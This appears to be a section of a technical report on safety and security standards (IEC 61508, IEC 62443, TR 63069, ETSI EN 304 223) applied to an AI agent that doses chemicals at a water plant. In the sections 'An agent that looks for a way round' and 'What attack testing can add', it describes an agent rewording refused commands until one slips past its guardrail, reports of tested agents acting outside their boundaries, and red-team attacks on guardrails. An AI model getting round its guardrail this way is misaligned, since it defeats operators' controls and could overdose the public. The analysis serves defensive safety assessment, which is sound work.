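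According to the book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, an intruder can undermine a safety argument by creating a hazard, making a known hazard more frequent, or stopping a safety function from working. In its example, engineers expect a chemical reactor to overheat no more than once a year. If an intruder overheats it every day, the reactor may wear out in a way the safety analysis did not cover.

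The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider foreseeable malevolent action when they identify hazards. It recommends, but does not require, that they analyse any security threat they find. According to the chapter, the standard requires no specific action to make a system secure. IEC 61511 goes further by requiring a plant to assess the security risks to its safety system, design the system to be resilient against them, and protect access to the interface engineers use to change its program.

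The third edition of IEC 61508 still applies its security requirements only to the hazard and risk analysis. For everything else, IEC refers readers to the IEC 62443 series on industrial security, the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security, and IEC TR 63069, a technical report on coordinating safety and security. In the 2025 draft, IEC also called it "essential" to take protective measures throughout the life of the system once an assessment had found a foreseeable threat. The catalogue summary of the final text does not include that sentence.

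A SIL 3 certificate for the plant's dose limit would therefore support the claim that the limit stops a dose above 3 milligrams per litre, but not the claim that an intruder cannot raise the limit to 30.

### Security levels in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 has its own scale of four security levels (SLs), whose names are easy to confuse with SILs. An SL describes the kind of attacker that a system should resist. This table follows the summary in *IEC 62443 Standard*, a page from Schneider Electric, which manufactures control equipment.

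| Level | Typical threat | Skills | Means | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violations | None | Unintentional | One individual |
| SL 2 | Cybercriminal or hacker | General | Simple | Low, one isolated individual |
| SL 3 | Hacktivist or terrorist | Specific to industrial control | Sophisticated attack | Moderate, a group of hackers |
| SL 4 | Nation state | Specific to industrial control | Sophisticated campaign | Extended, teams from several disciplines |

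The security levels contain no failure probability. A SIL 3 function in high-demand mode should fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours, whereas an SL 3 system meets a list of requirements chosen with a certain attacker in mind, which provides no number to multiply by a demand rate. Descriptions of the attackers also vary. The documentation for PLCnext, a range of industrial controllers, describes the typical threat at SL 3 as experts, including companies, who attack for profit. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* criticises levels based on attackers because they make a security risk hard to compare with a company's other risks, and reports that many companies instead grade systems by the consequences of an attack.

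Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, finds no simple match between safety integrity levels and security levels (SLs), but still recommends that safety-related systems meet the requirements of SL 1. This makes sense because SL 1 concerns mistakes, which a safety analysis has to cover anyway.

In IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the part of the series on whole systems, the plant's owner sets a target level, suppliers state what level their products are capable of, and an audit establishes the level achieved. This resembles the distinction between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability of its elements. The requirements fall into IEC's seven groups:

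- identification and authentication
- control over what each user may do
- system integrity
- data confidentiality
- restricted data flow
- timely response to events
- availability of resources

These groups cover how a command arrives much better than what it contains. The dosing agent could log in correctly, use only its own permissions and send an intact message over an approved connection, and the message could still contain the one command the guardrail misses.

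### Applying both sets of standards

Braband's *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) described IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 as only loosely linked. TR 63069, published as IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), gives guidance on using them together. It defines a "security environment" as an area where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective. Inside such an area, safety engineers can reasonably calculate failure rates as usual and leave attacks to security engineers. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) identifies the parts of IEC 62443 that matter for machine safety controls.

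Separating safety work from security work helps because new attacks may appear every week, while a safety certificate should last for years. But the separation cannot be complete, because a security update changes certified software. Engineers have to analyse the update's effect on safety, and the plant may have to run with a known weakness until they finish. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion titled *IEC TR 63069* rejected the idea that safety and security analysis can be entirely separate.

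Another participant asked whether a security function that admits only approved commands needs the same assurance as the safety function it protects. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, agreed that it does and called the matter "another can of worms". At the water plant, the software that controls who may change the SIL 3 dose limit would then also need SC 3.

A language-model guardrail fits this division of labour badly. The same weights determine which accidental and deliberate commands it misses, and nobody can show that its defence against deliberate ones is "effective" in the sense of TR 63069.

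### ETSI EN 304 223

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has written a security standard specifically for AI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025 and published it on 15 January 2026, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, a trade press article. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for the whole life of an AI system.

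Developers and operators must design AI systems to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. They may give a system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Operators must log what the system and its users do, and should use independent security testers. Developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again.

All of this would help the water plant, but ETSI sets no failure rates or graded levels and does not specify how strong an attack the system must withstand. It also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. An assessor could accept compliance as evidence of careful work but could not derive a risk-reduction factor from it.

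### An agent that looks for a way round

The fail-safe designs described earlier keep the agent away from its limits, but their calculations assume its unsafe commands are mistakes rather than attempts to get past a protection. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that agents under test had acted outside their intended boundaries. An assessor therefore needs evidence that an agent does not work against its limits.

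An agent does not need a hostile aim to behave like an attacker. If the guardrail rejects a command, the agent may reword it and try again simply to finish its task. Suppose the guardrail misses any given wording with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. After 50 wordings, the chance that one has got through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Suspending the agent after three refusals would keep the figure at about 3%. The coded dose limit does not have this problem, because it compares a number with a maximum, and new wording does not change the number.

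### Claims that hold against an attacker

If the dose limit stops every excessive dose, no input makes it fail, so its failure probability is zero for any profile, including one an attacker chooses. Hardware can still break, but the earlier calculation for the limit and the concentration trip assumed that an unsafe command arrives as soon as the limit breaks. Its result of one overdose in 10,000 years therefore holds even if an attacker controls the agent and makes every command unsafe.

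This requires that the attacker cannot reach the limit, the trip or their sensors, and it covers only overdoses. An attacker in control of the agent could stop dosing, so the plant needs a separate function that maintains a minimum dose.

Removing access supports an equally firm claim, if the access is really gone. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* summarises a 2015 report on nuclear plants by Chatham House, a British research institute, which found undocumented internet connections and unchanged factory passwords. In 1992, a contractor's infected computer passed malware to a plant through a private connection intended for secure maintenance. Engineers therefore have to inspect the actual network repeatedly instead of relying on the design drawings. One remedy is a data diode, an optical link with a laser at one end and a receiver at the other, that carries data in only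 one direction. The trip could send its readings to the agent through such a link, and the agent could not send anything back.

Monitoring with fast withdrawal supports a weaker claim, because it limits how often an attacker can repeat a failure but does not prevent the first one. If someone resends the missed command every hour and staff disconnect the agent within ten minutes of the first overdose, there is one overdose instead of dozens. That helps little when the plant can tolerate only one overdose in 10,000 years, but it is valuable for smaller harms such as wasted chemicals or false entries in a report.

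Withdrawal works only if the plant can run without the agent. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, which at the plant could mean returning control to the conventional dosing controller. Staff should not wait for a repaired guardrail, since that would be a new version and would need new tests. The response must also leave emergency controls available. IEC warns that security measures should not cause the loss of essential functions, for example by locking an operator out of closing the outlet valve.

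### What attack testing can add

Developers can reply that they already pay people to attack their guardrails, and that this is much better evidence than ordinary use. This is a reasonable reply, because these attackers try inputs that rarely occur in ordinary use, and each weakness they find proves there is a fault that someone can then fix. Developers can also use the results to estimate how much skill and time a successful attack takes. "Five specialists failed to get past it in a month" is a useful claim, closer in form to a security level than to a SIL.

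Recent attack testing of Anthropic's classifiers showed that a learned guardrail can stop almost every attempt and still have a serious weakness. Single attempts are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed profile, so an assessor could treat each team of testers as one trial instead. If 30 independent teams all fail, the zero-failure formula supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that no more than about one comparable team in ten would succeed. But if 100 such teams later attack the guardrail, each with a one in ten chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

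1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ > 99.99%.

That team can then repeat its success or tell others about it. Real attackers may also be more skilled than the testers, or use a technique that nobody knew at the time of the test.

A successful attack is therefore a good reason to refuse credit until the developers have fixed the weakness and tested again. An unsuccessful attack can support using the guardrail behind other protections, but not claiming a larger risk-reduction factor. Even the factor of 10 that seemed defensible for a narrow, frozen guardrail applies only to accidental commands, because the factor falls to 1 against someone who already knows a command the guardrail misses.
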